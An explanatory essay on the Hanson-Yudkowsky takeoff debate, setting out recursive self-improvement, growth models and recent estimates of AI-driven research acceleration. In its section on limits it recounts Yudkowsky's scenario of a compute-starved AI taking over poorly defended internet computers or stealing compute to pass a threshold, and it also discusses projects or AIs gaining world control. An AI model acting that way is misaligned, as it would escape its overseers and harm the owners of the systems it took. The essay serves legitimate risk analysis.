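# One AI system or a broad economy: the debate over how advanced AI would arrive

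## The question and the texts that argued over it

Researchers call the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it "takeoff". They have disagreed since at least the 1990s about what the world would look like during it. Some expected one project to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the tasks people routinely do) and then pull far ahead of everyone else. Others expected ability to rise across a whole economy of systems and firms, with nobody far in front. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at greatest length, on a shared blog in late 2008. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

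In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team of programmers in a basement finds a few deep insights, combines them with other researchers' published work, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, with little needed from outside, a process he called recursive self-improvement. Hanson understood him to mean that the AI might go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world in a few weeks. Yudkowsky allowed for some years of ordinary work before this rise began, and wrote that his argument would hold equally well whether the rise took two years or one week. This is a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one project or system gets far ahead of everyone else, mostly through its own internal progress.

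Hanson describes an economy-wide takeoff, in which many developers sell AI systems to paying customers, most of them keep to common standards, and they buy, copy and leak one another's improvements. In a live debate in 2011, he imagined a new version coming out every day, each one percent better than the last. After a year of this, the systems would be about 38 times better, but if everyone got each version as it appeared, no developer would get far ahead.

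### Speed, concentration, unity, control

The pictures differ in several ways, which debaters often treated as one. Speed is the difference people notice, but the two men disagree about it less than people might expect. Hanson looked at the jumps in growth that came with the first humans, farming and industry, and guessed that the next jump would take a few years at most and would leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took up the gradualist side, set a much milder test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output, which now doubles in about 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

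Concentration, meaning how much of the new ability one project holds, depends on how far that project can get before its rivals catch up, not on its speed alone. At the 2011 debate, an audience member asked whether a faster climb made a local takeoff more likely. Both debaters agreed that it did, if every other speed stayed the same. But Hanson added that a one-year climb would be slow in an economy that doubled every month.

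Whether general ability sits in one system or in many parts is a separate question from whether one company dominates. A company could dominate by owning a thousand narrow systems and sharing none of them, while a thousand companies could each run a copy of the same general system without any of them dominating. Yudkowsky did think, though, that a complete mind would find it easier to pull ahead alone because it would need little from others.

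The debate is also about control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be, for example, a world government or one very powerful AI. A world with thousands of competing AI developers could therefore still be a singleton, if one authority stood above them all. People could also lose control without a singleton. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't zoom ahead of each other than to argue that AIs as a group wouldn't zoom ahead of humans.

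Astral Codex Ten shows how easily the question of how fast AI takes off merges with the question of who controls it. In its account, political and economic competition decides the outcome of a slow takeoff and no one is really in charge, while a fast takeoff gives whoever has the first AI complete control. Both claims may be true, but concluding that a fast takeoff puts one actor in control takes further steps, and most of the argument is about those steps.

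### The texts in order

The debate starts with the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which carries a 1965 copyright, though some catalogues file it under 1966. Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

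Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean the point past which an author or forecaster can no longer model what smarter minds would do. By Yudkowsky's 2011 account, Vinge had tried to write a story about a man who raises his own intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying nobody could write it. In a 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

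Hanson brought economics into the debate in the 1990s. In a 1998 manuscript, he described human history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before. In another paper, he added computer-based workers to a simple model of economic growth. He also wrote about whole brain emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. He expected ems to arrive before any other human-level AI, which helps explain why the workers in his future economies are so humanlike.

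Bostrom's short paper on the singleton followed in 2006. He defined the term without reference to AI, which let people treat who would hold power after a takeoff and how the takeoff would go as separate questions.

The blog debate opened on 12 November 2008 with a post by Hanson about an imaginary company and ran into mid-December. Carl Shulman, one of two guests, wrote about brain emulations, or "ems". By Yudkowsky's later account, he argued that whoever could run ems ten percent faster than anyone else would soon control the market for them. The argument was important because it implied a winner-take-all outcome in the scenario Hanson himself favoured. James Miller, the other guest, contributed a post on "billion dollar bots".

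Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Before the debate the audience split 45 for and 40 against; afterwards it was 32 for and 33 against. Hanson described this as a win, putting the word in quotation marks, and said it probably meant little because contrarians usually win such debates. Judging by the totals, more people became undecided than changed sides.

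The 2013 book added a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky on the returns to self-improvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employed Yudkowsky, published the book, though Hanson's posts and comments appear beside Yudkowsky's throughout.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom connected the speed of a takeoff to its political result through what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Christiano restated the gradualist case in 2018 without relying on ems. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published a report that dropped the shared assumption that general ability would belong to a single agent. He proposed that it could belong instead to a growing collection of AI services. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described a related possibility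 they called patchwork AGI, in which general ability appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

### What each debater counted as evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that someone should be working on making it friendly. After weeks of posts, they still disagreed, largely over how anyone could know about such an event in advance.

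Hanson trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher before he became an economist at George Mason University. He trusted concepts that a large research community had already used on many cases. His rule was to test a method on near events and then apply it to far ones. For example, to learn whether prediction markets can forecast distant events, a company should test them on events that will be decided soon, where it can collect many results and compare the markets with rival methods. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so a theory that its author built for one unprecedented event deserves little trust.

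Hanson applied this rule to Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was about as close as any group had come to deliberately improving its own means of improvement. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and the tools had not made even their makers radically productive. Hanson concluded that such tools need thousands of small insights from a wide community, and asked why a small AI project should be different.

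Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He had spent his career at the institute that published the book, trying to work out what goes on inside a mind. He sorted forecasting problems by how much their causes resemble familiar ones. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket that has never flown because they know how every part behaves. For a building or software project, planners get better estimates by looking up how long similar projects took. When the causes themselves change, he thought, neither method works, and people can at best reason about the new causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. For example, he was willing to say that chips would improve faster if the engineers who improve them began to think a million times faster, but not when the doubling time of computing power would halve.

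Yudkowsky also attacked the claim that economists' concepts had passed their tests. One growth theory pictures new ideas as combinations of old ones taken three at a time, so that N ideas allow N!/(3!(N−3)!) combinations. But the rest of the theory, he argued, uses only the claim that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Many other theories imply the same thing, so the historical record can't favour this one. He thought Hanson's own paper on machine workers was no better vetted than the models Hanson was rejecting, since it made such workers cheaper over time but never considered that they might think faster. Hanson replied that a single quantity of labour in a model already combines headcount, hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky didn't accept that these are interchangeable, writing that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

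In a short exchange on method, Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer of that time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a limit of Hanson's rule, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's alternative would have done better.

Neither man had much data. Hanson had three or four past jumps in growth, and he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky had two cases that he thought were the proper comparisons, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Both also backed the wrong route to capable AI. Hanson backed brain emulation, but Astral Codex Ten notes that machine learning moved much faster. Yudkowsky in 2008 described telling people that he was "emphatically not"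 using neural networks, because nobody understood how they reached their answers. So it seems fairest to use both methods as sources of hypotheses and check each hypothesis separately.

### The case for a local takeoff

Hanson complained in 2008 that he kept having to write out Yudkowsky's argument himself. Spelled out as premises, it comes to something like this:

1. Self-improvement accelerates. Each gain in an AI's ability makes the next gain come sooner, by enough to overcome diminishing returns.
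2. General ability comes in one system. An AI that can match people at a task such as scientific research will need a whole mind, and will be able to learn most other tasks too.
3. The gains stay inside one project. Rivals can't copy, buy or rediscover the improvements fast enough to keep up.
4. A lead becomes control. The project or system in front can turn its advantage into power over everyone else before anyone stops it.

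Yudkowsky described his case as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several facts would be enough to produce a sudden rise. He named the feedback from self-improvement, the small change in brain design that separates people from chimpanzees, and the ease of giving an AI a thousand times more hardware. This is a fair defence of the claim that progress would speed up sharply, but not of the whole list of premises. A sharp rise leaves one project in charge only if the gains also stay with that project and its lead gives it power. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all four at about 24 percent. But the premises aren't independent, since a faster rise leaves rivals less time to copy anything, so that person's figure should be somewhat higher.

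The case could most easily do without the premise about one general system. A project with a thousand specialised systems and good security could still pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. The next four sections test the premises in the order given here.

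## Whether self-improving AI would keep speeding up

In a paragraph that Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition design better machines than people can, that its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

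The machine is by definition a better designer than people are, but each round of improvement could still bring a smaller gain than the last or take longer. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing step the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

One of Yudkowsky's examples in his debate with Hanson shows how rounds of self-improvement can go on forever and still amount to little. An optimising compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and speeds the code up. Suppose someone runs one on its own source code and it becomes 20 percent faster. The faster compiler has time to find a few more speed-ups, so the next pass leaves it 24 percent faster than the original, the one after that leaves it 24.8 percent faster, and further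 passes never take it past 25 percent.

Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, got further. It followed rules of thumb and could revise them, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its revisions soon stopped leading to further revisions, even though Lenat helped prune the rules.

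### Yudkowsky's version and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky listed several ways progress can suddenly speed up to explain why an AI might do better than Eurisko. In a cascade, one development leads to another. Farming, for example, produced surpluses that supported cities and specialists. It also led to regular trade, then debt records, then writing. People can make a run of quick gains this way without trying any harder. An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. Yudkowsky expected AIs to jump ahead when they could do AI theory themselves. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input, as when a saver reinvests the interest on a bond.

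He cared most about the kind of cycle called recursion, in which the mind doing the work produces a better version of itself. People have used their discoveries to feed more people, train specialists and build computers, but they have never rewired the basic circuits of the brain. An AI that wrote a better algorithm for storing memories could start using it at once, so he didn't think past growth was a good guide to what would follow.

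He explained the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up uranium and graphite. The number k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. If k is below 1, any burst of neutrons dies away, and if it is above 1, the burst grows. On 2 December the team slowly withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons. At each step the reading rose and levelled off, until k passed 1 and the reading kept climbing. At a k of 0.9994 the reading would have levelled off again, but at 1.0006 the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

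The speed of the reaction also depended on how long each round took. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron count takes about 1,160 rounds to double. A round in Fermi's pile lasted about a tenth of a second on average because 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, so doubling took about two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that without these late neutrons, a pile at the same k would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI project that can improve itself by changing its software finishes a round much sooner than one that has to build a new chip factory first.

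In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky sorted the possible outcomes by their metaphorical k. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. This could happen if the return on thinking grew only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invested a million units of work in itself would then get back about 14, and investing those 14 as well would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and economic growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If k is far above 1, the first system to pass the threshold improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

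Yudkowsky's evidence for explosive growth came mostly from evolution. Natural selection searches blindly, at what he took to be a roughly constant rate, yet it didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is also only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. He concluded that better minds didn't become much harder to find as evolution approached the human level. He added that once a mind's improvements feed back into the mind itself, progress should either stall or accelerate explosively, and that only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow.

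This is decent evidence against the view that progress would slow to logarithmic growth. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because engineers who look for the best ideas first may run out of good ideas in a way that a blind search doesn't.

### Equations that reach infinity

To show what recursion does to a growth curve, Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. Moore's law is the observation that chips double in performance about every 18 months. He supposed that this depends on how long engineers have spent thinking, which for human engineers comes to the same thing as calendar time. Let y be the total thinking time that the engineers have had, in suitable units, so that chip speed is e^y. Engineers on those chips think e^y times as fast, and so they build up thinking time at that rate:

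dy/dt = e^y, with solution y = −ln(C − t)

Here t is calendar time and C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, the quantity C − t shrinks to zero and y goes to infinity. To see why, follow the doublings. The first takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 calendar months, then 4.5, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. (If the chips improve smoothly and not in steps, it comes to about 26.)

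The same thing happens in a simpler equation, dy/dt = y². Ordinary exponential growth follows dy/dt = y, so the quantity always grows at the same percentage rate. With y², the percentage rate is y itself, so it rises as the quantity rises. Starting from 1 at t = 0, exponential growth reaches 2.46 at t = 0.9 and 2.69 at t = 0.99, while the squared version reaches 10 and then 100. At t = 1, the squared version has no finite value.

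Nothing physical can become infinite, and Yudkowsky said his example was not the tiniest bit realistic. It includes faster minds but not smarter ones, and he considered smarter minds the interesting part. Chips would also run into physical limits. If chip progress would have stalled for ten years with human engineers, in his example it would still stall for ten years of the engineers' thinking time, but that might be a few weeks on the calendar.

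He also proposed telling strong feedback from weak by giving researchers better tools and seeing how much faster they work. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, Moore's law would hardly have changed, with chips doubling about every 17 months. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster. Economists are now trying to measure something similar for AI.

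### Hanson's replies and his rival forecast

Hanson thought economies were already full of feedback like this. Better transport lets firms trade over a wider area, so they specialise more, and some specialise in improving transport further. A larger population contains more inventors. But such feedback has rarely changed growth rates. In the post that opened the debate, he counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had a large and lasting effect on world growth.

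Yudkowsky answered that these were weak loops, like a saver who buys one bond and spends the interest. By "adding a recursion" he meant turning a process that grows as y = F(t) into one that grows as dy/dt = F(y). Hanson replied that it was an open question which AIs would do that. He added that under such a yes-or-no definition, it made no sense to call Engelbart's tools insufficiently recursive, as Yudkowsky had. This last objection seems right, and it suggests that the strength of a loop is what matters.

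Yudkowsky also asked why there should be any fundamental diminishing returns. He argued that human economies slow down because of poor incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation and taxes, and that a single mind would have none of these problems. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. This is a good answer because it would apply to one mind as much as to a whole economy, but it doesn't settle whether improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

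Hanson's best-known reply is a parody of Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either die out or grow explosively. It draws on the "hockey-stick" forecasts that start-ups used to show investors, in which sales stay flat for a while and then shoot up. Hanson imagined a firm that examines many models of demand and finds that nearly all of them give either very slow or very fast growth. Investors would lose a million dollars if growth were slow and make billions if it were fast, so the firm argues that the investment is worth making even if the chance of fast growth is 0.1 percent. But very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, however many models predict it.

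Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would never take off, but pointed out that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law can rule out hockey-stick growth. Hanson said he did not deny that explosive growth sometimes happens, but that being able to write down a model of an explosion is little evidence that one will happen. Hanson's argument was stronger, because Yudkowsky's equations show only what happens if the feedback is strong enough.

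Hanson himself forecasts that growth will jump to a faster rate and then stay at that rate. He bases this on the growth modes he described in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where he adjusted the economist Brad De Long's estimates of long-run world output. He estimated the size of the next jump from the last two. The growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry, according to the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies.

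Hanson presented the forecast to general readers in June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he wrote that a transition like the past two would speed growth up by 60 to 250 times, starting from an economy that doubles in about 15 years. Those factors imply a doubling time of three weeks to three months, slower than the week to a month he forecast. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and perhaps to grow a million-fold in the two years after that. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* found this hard to believe. Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine had made him sound too bold by printing "I expect" where his last draft had said "may".

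The article also describes the forces that determine whether growth speeds up or slows down in any era. Using up the easy ideas slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. Economists have since turned this into a condition they can check against data.

### A condition that researchers can measure

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level. Let L stand for the amount of research labour. A standard model of innovation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, then has

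dA/dt = A^(1−β) · L^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers and any positive β, growth slows as A rises, which is the effect Hanson describes as low-hanging fruit.

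Now suppose AI does the research, so that research labour grows in step with the software and L can be set equal to A. The growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ/β exceeds 1. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, a tenfold rise in A multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. If β is 1.25 instead, the same rise multiplies it by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56.

The ratio λ/β plays much the same role as k, except that neutrons only start to multiply when k passes 1, whereas software that is already improving starts to improve faster when λ/β passes 1. Below 1, the software still improves, but each further gain takes longer. The table below shows how long successive tenfold gains would take for software that starts out tripling in efficiency each year, with λ = 1 throughout.

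| λ/β | First tenfold gain | Next tenfold gain | Next tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (β = 0.8) | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 1 (β = 1) | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.8 (β = 1.25) | 2.8 years | 5.0 years | 9.0 years |

A thousandfold improvement therefore takes a little over three years in the top row and about 17 in the bottom row. So it seems that people could keep up, at least for a while, under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky thought. In the top row, the equation still goes to infinity after about four and a half years, unless something else limits the growth.

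### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether self-improving AI would keep speeding up in a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought, using the history of software and AI algorithms. The fullest later treatment is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to that paper, both Eth and Davidson and an earlier survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues found that a growing stock of algorithms isn't enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. Any acceleration has to come from AI's own contribution to research.

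Cunningham and colleagues estimated λ/β by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that is valid if software has been improving at a steady pace. They relied heavily on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in the first stage of training has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, the ratio is 1, which is on the boundary.

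That number could easily be wrong in either direction. A 2026 Epoch AI estimate that counts every stage of development found software improving tenfold a year, which would put the ratio at about 2.1. Another study found that algorithms for small training runs improved only 1.5-fold a year, which would put it near 0.4. Both cases worked through above, 1.25 and 0.8, are well within this range. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

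The worked cases also assumed that research labour grows in step with software. Cunningham and colleagues tried to check this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score. Tripling computing power has historically raised a model's score by about 7 points, and they assumed that tripling the efficiency of algorithms would do the same. Each additional point therefore requires algorithms that are roughly 15 percent more efficient. If the ratio λ/β is 1, progress keeps accelerating only if each new point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

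They then estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey published with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the company's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. Reaching 15 percent a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

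Even 9 percent may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent a point. These gains are also only on tasks that people do, and research depends on chips and experiments as well.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI tools made them slower, so most of the gain probably came later. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, it would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. If software improves tenfold a year and the other figures stay the same, it drops to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent average would exceed it. On balance, AI research is probably not yet speeding itself up in a lasting way. The paper reaches the same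 conclusion and adds that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

The laboratories' other figures don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic says that the code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Both figures suggest that AI is getting more useful in the laboratory, but engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress.

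### Limits on the loop

Even if the software loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that one a hundred times cheaper would cut the total cost by just under half. Progress would then stall until AI could also speed up the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and they think growth spurts are likely because AI helps with some parts of training much more than others. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

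The computing power needed for experiments may be the most important limit. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research computing power for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other runs that the public never used directly. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and experiments to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

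Good algorithms may also need bigger training runs. Researchers have found that recent algorithms help much more at large scale than at small, so a better algorithm might do little without enough chips to use it. But laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were making their runs larger, and might find other kinds if chips were scarce. Some research also has to happen in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research and development. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Hanson about ten thousand researchers.

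Yudkowsky answered that a capable AI would look for a way around such limits. An AI short of computing power could buy or steal more, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a reactor's control rod back out. In 2008 he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its next planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, that could be enough to push it past the threshold. The argument is weaker now than in 2008, because leading AI projects already use so many chips that finding ten thousand times as many would be much harder.

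In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier predictions. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because an AI could build its successor even if each generation took longer than the last, a possibility that Good did not address.

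### Acceleration in one project or in a whole economy

None of the equations specify who owns A. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asks whether one AI could pass the threshold and whether "a global population of AIs" could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement carried out by a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, with no single program that rewrites itself.

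Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial feedback loop. Better AI earns more, and the earnings pay for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. They point out that the same equations can describe one company's revenue or the output of the whole economy. If one company keeps the earnings, the loop helps it get further ahead of its rivals. If many companies sell AI and all of them buy more chips, the loop speeds them up together. For now, the laboratories' spending depends more on investors' money than on revenue.

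Hanson thought a jump in growth would be local only if the barriers to sharing new knowledge were more like those between humans and chimpanzees than like those among early farmers or early industrial nations.

We can't tell from the measured ratio which of these to expect, because it comes from the field as a whole. The staff numbers cover several laboratories, the chip numbers cover the world, and the software gains come from companies that have learned a great deal from each other's work. A single project that cut itself off would have to make all its own discoveries, so its λ/β could be lower than the industry's even if its researchers were better.

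## Whether general ability comes in one system or many specialised ones

An AI can only improve itself if it can do AI research. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to do this would need general ability and could learn most other jobs too. If he was wrong, someone could build an excellent AI researcher that couldn't do other jobs. It would depend on people and other systems for those, and Hanson's economy of many specialised AIs would be the more natural result.

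Yudkowsky gave his main argument in a December 2008 post describing the future he thought Hanson expected. In that future, each AI has human-level skill in its own field, including enough common sense to handle situations its makers never planned for, but no AI does everything people do, and only the whole population of AIs is more capable than a person. Yudkowsky thought this as odd as a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A toaster factory relies on steel, wire and electricity, and an economy that can supply those can supply most of what a dishwasher needs. He thought human skills similarly rely on shared resources, because the brain's specialised parts pass information to one another and the same parts help with many skills.

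He accepted that a machine could do one job well in an inhuman way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. But he didn't expect such a narrow machine to achieve humanlike performance at biology research. Research involves forming new hypotheses, using very abstract ideas and planning over long periods in the real world. He thought an AI that could replace a human biology researcher could learn many other jobs.

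The analogy supports a shared base of skills better than it supports a single system, because different firms own the steelworks, the power stations and the toaster factory. Whether one AI has to contain the whole base depends on how much is lost when systems pass work to one another. In 2008, AI programs could hardly use one another's learned content, which was a large part of why Yudkowsky expected one system to do everything.

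### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky also thought the machinery behind general ability might be fairly simple, because so little separates people from chimpanzees. He made the argument most fully at Jane Street, in remarks a reader transcribed in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. The human and chimpanzee lines split about five million years ago, too recently, he thought, for evolution to have added much complex machinery. About 95 percent of their DNA is the same, and scans show nearly the same brain areas, some of them larger in people. Yet chimpanzees take no part in the human economy. They know things that most people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but this doesn't put them ahead in any science. An ape named Kanzi learned human skills as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother, but he didn't become a scientist either. Yudkowsky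 concluded that design matters more than content, because only a creature with the right design can acquire the content.

He then guessed that AI researchers still lacked about ten insights, each about as important as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He reasoned that the brain's design must be short, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, he took at least 90 percent of that to be junk, and the rest has to describe the whole body. He arrived at ten by comparing what cognitive scientists already understood with what they didn't, and he admitted that this was closer to intuition than to calculation. One reader of the transcript gave a good reason to distrust the estimate, which is that a short description can be very hard to understand. A megabyte containing a thousand deep ideas would be harder to work out than a far larger file that mostly listed parts.

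In 2008 Yudkowsky had been more cautious, writing that the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold. A few million years is enough time for many adaptations, which together could account for the gap. And if the decisive change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, AI developers shouldn't expect a jump at the same point.

Hanson attributed the gap to culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, posted on Overcoming Bias after the 2011 event, he argued that language let people pass on insights more precisely, while free hands and wider travel gave them more use for what they learned. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it for insights to accumulate. Chimpanzees have too little, and they couldn't copy the people who had more. He added that whatever set the first humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but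 didn't immediately increase it. That pattern fits a change that mainly helped people spread innovations.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and took this as weak evidence for a few general mechanisms. Hanson replied that the pattern could come from clever people marrying each other, or from some overall resource in brain chemistry. Yudkowsky also argued that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson replied that they can't hold simple jobs either, although they seem clever enough, because most animals refuse to take orders.

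Both accounts fit what we know about chimpanzees, so we can't use the comparison to choose between them. But Hanson's also allows for a sudden jump. If people pulled ahead of chimpanzees by becoming able to absorb culture, an AI might pass a similar threshold once it could absorb what people have written.

### Cities, content and Cyc

Hanson thought a mind's general design mattered less than the mass of knowledge, routines and strategies in it, and he compared minds to cities to explain why. In 2010 he cited estimates that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because people want to be near the other people there. He then imagined planners who discover a deep theory of cities, use it to build a far better one, and get so rich that they take over the world. He argued that nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get many details right,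 and people can't get those details from a flash of insight. At Jane Street he said that few people would leave New York for a better-designed city in the desert.

Hanson took much of this from Lenat. After his program Eurisko stalled, Lenat decided that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. In the 1980s he began Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, as statements in a formal language, until the system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson defended Cyc warmly in December 2008. He admitted that it held only a small fraction of common sense, but said no other source came close to it in size and scope. He expected that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's contents.

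Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play the same chess. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but its "Paris" would be a meaningless label linked to other meaningless labels. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard or spoke were replaced with a random symbol.

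Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and Hanson had a point about the test. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and the builders of the leading ones didn't need Cyc. They turn each word or part of a word into an arbitrary number, so the models begin with the kind of meaningless labels that Yudkowsky complained about and learn how to use them from patterns in the text. Lenat's team had such labels too, but it wrote the connections between them by hand and could never write enough.

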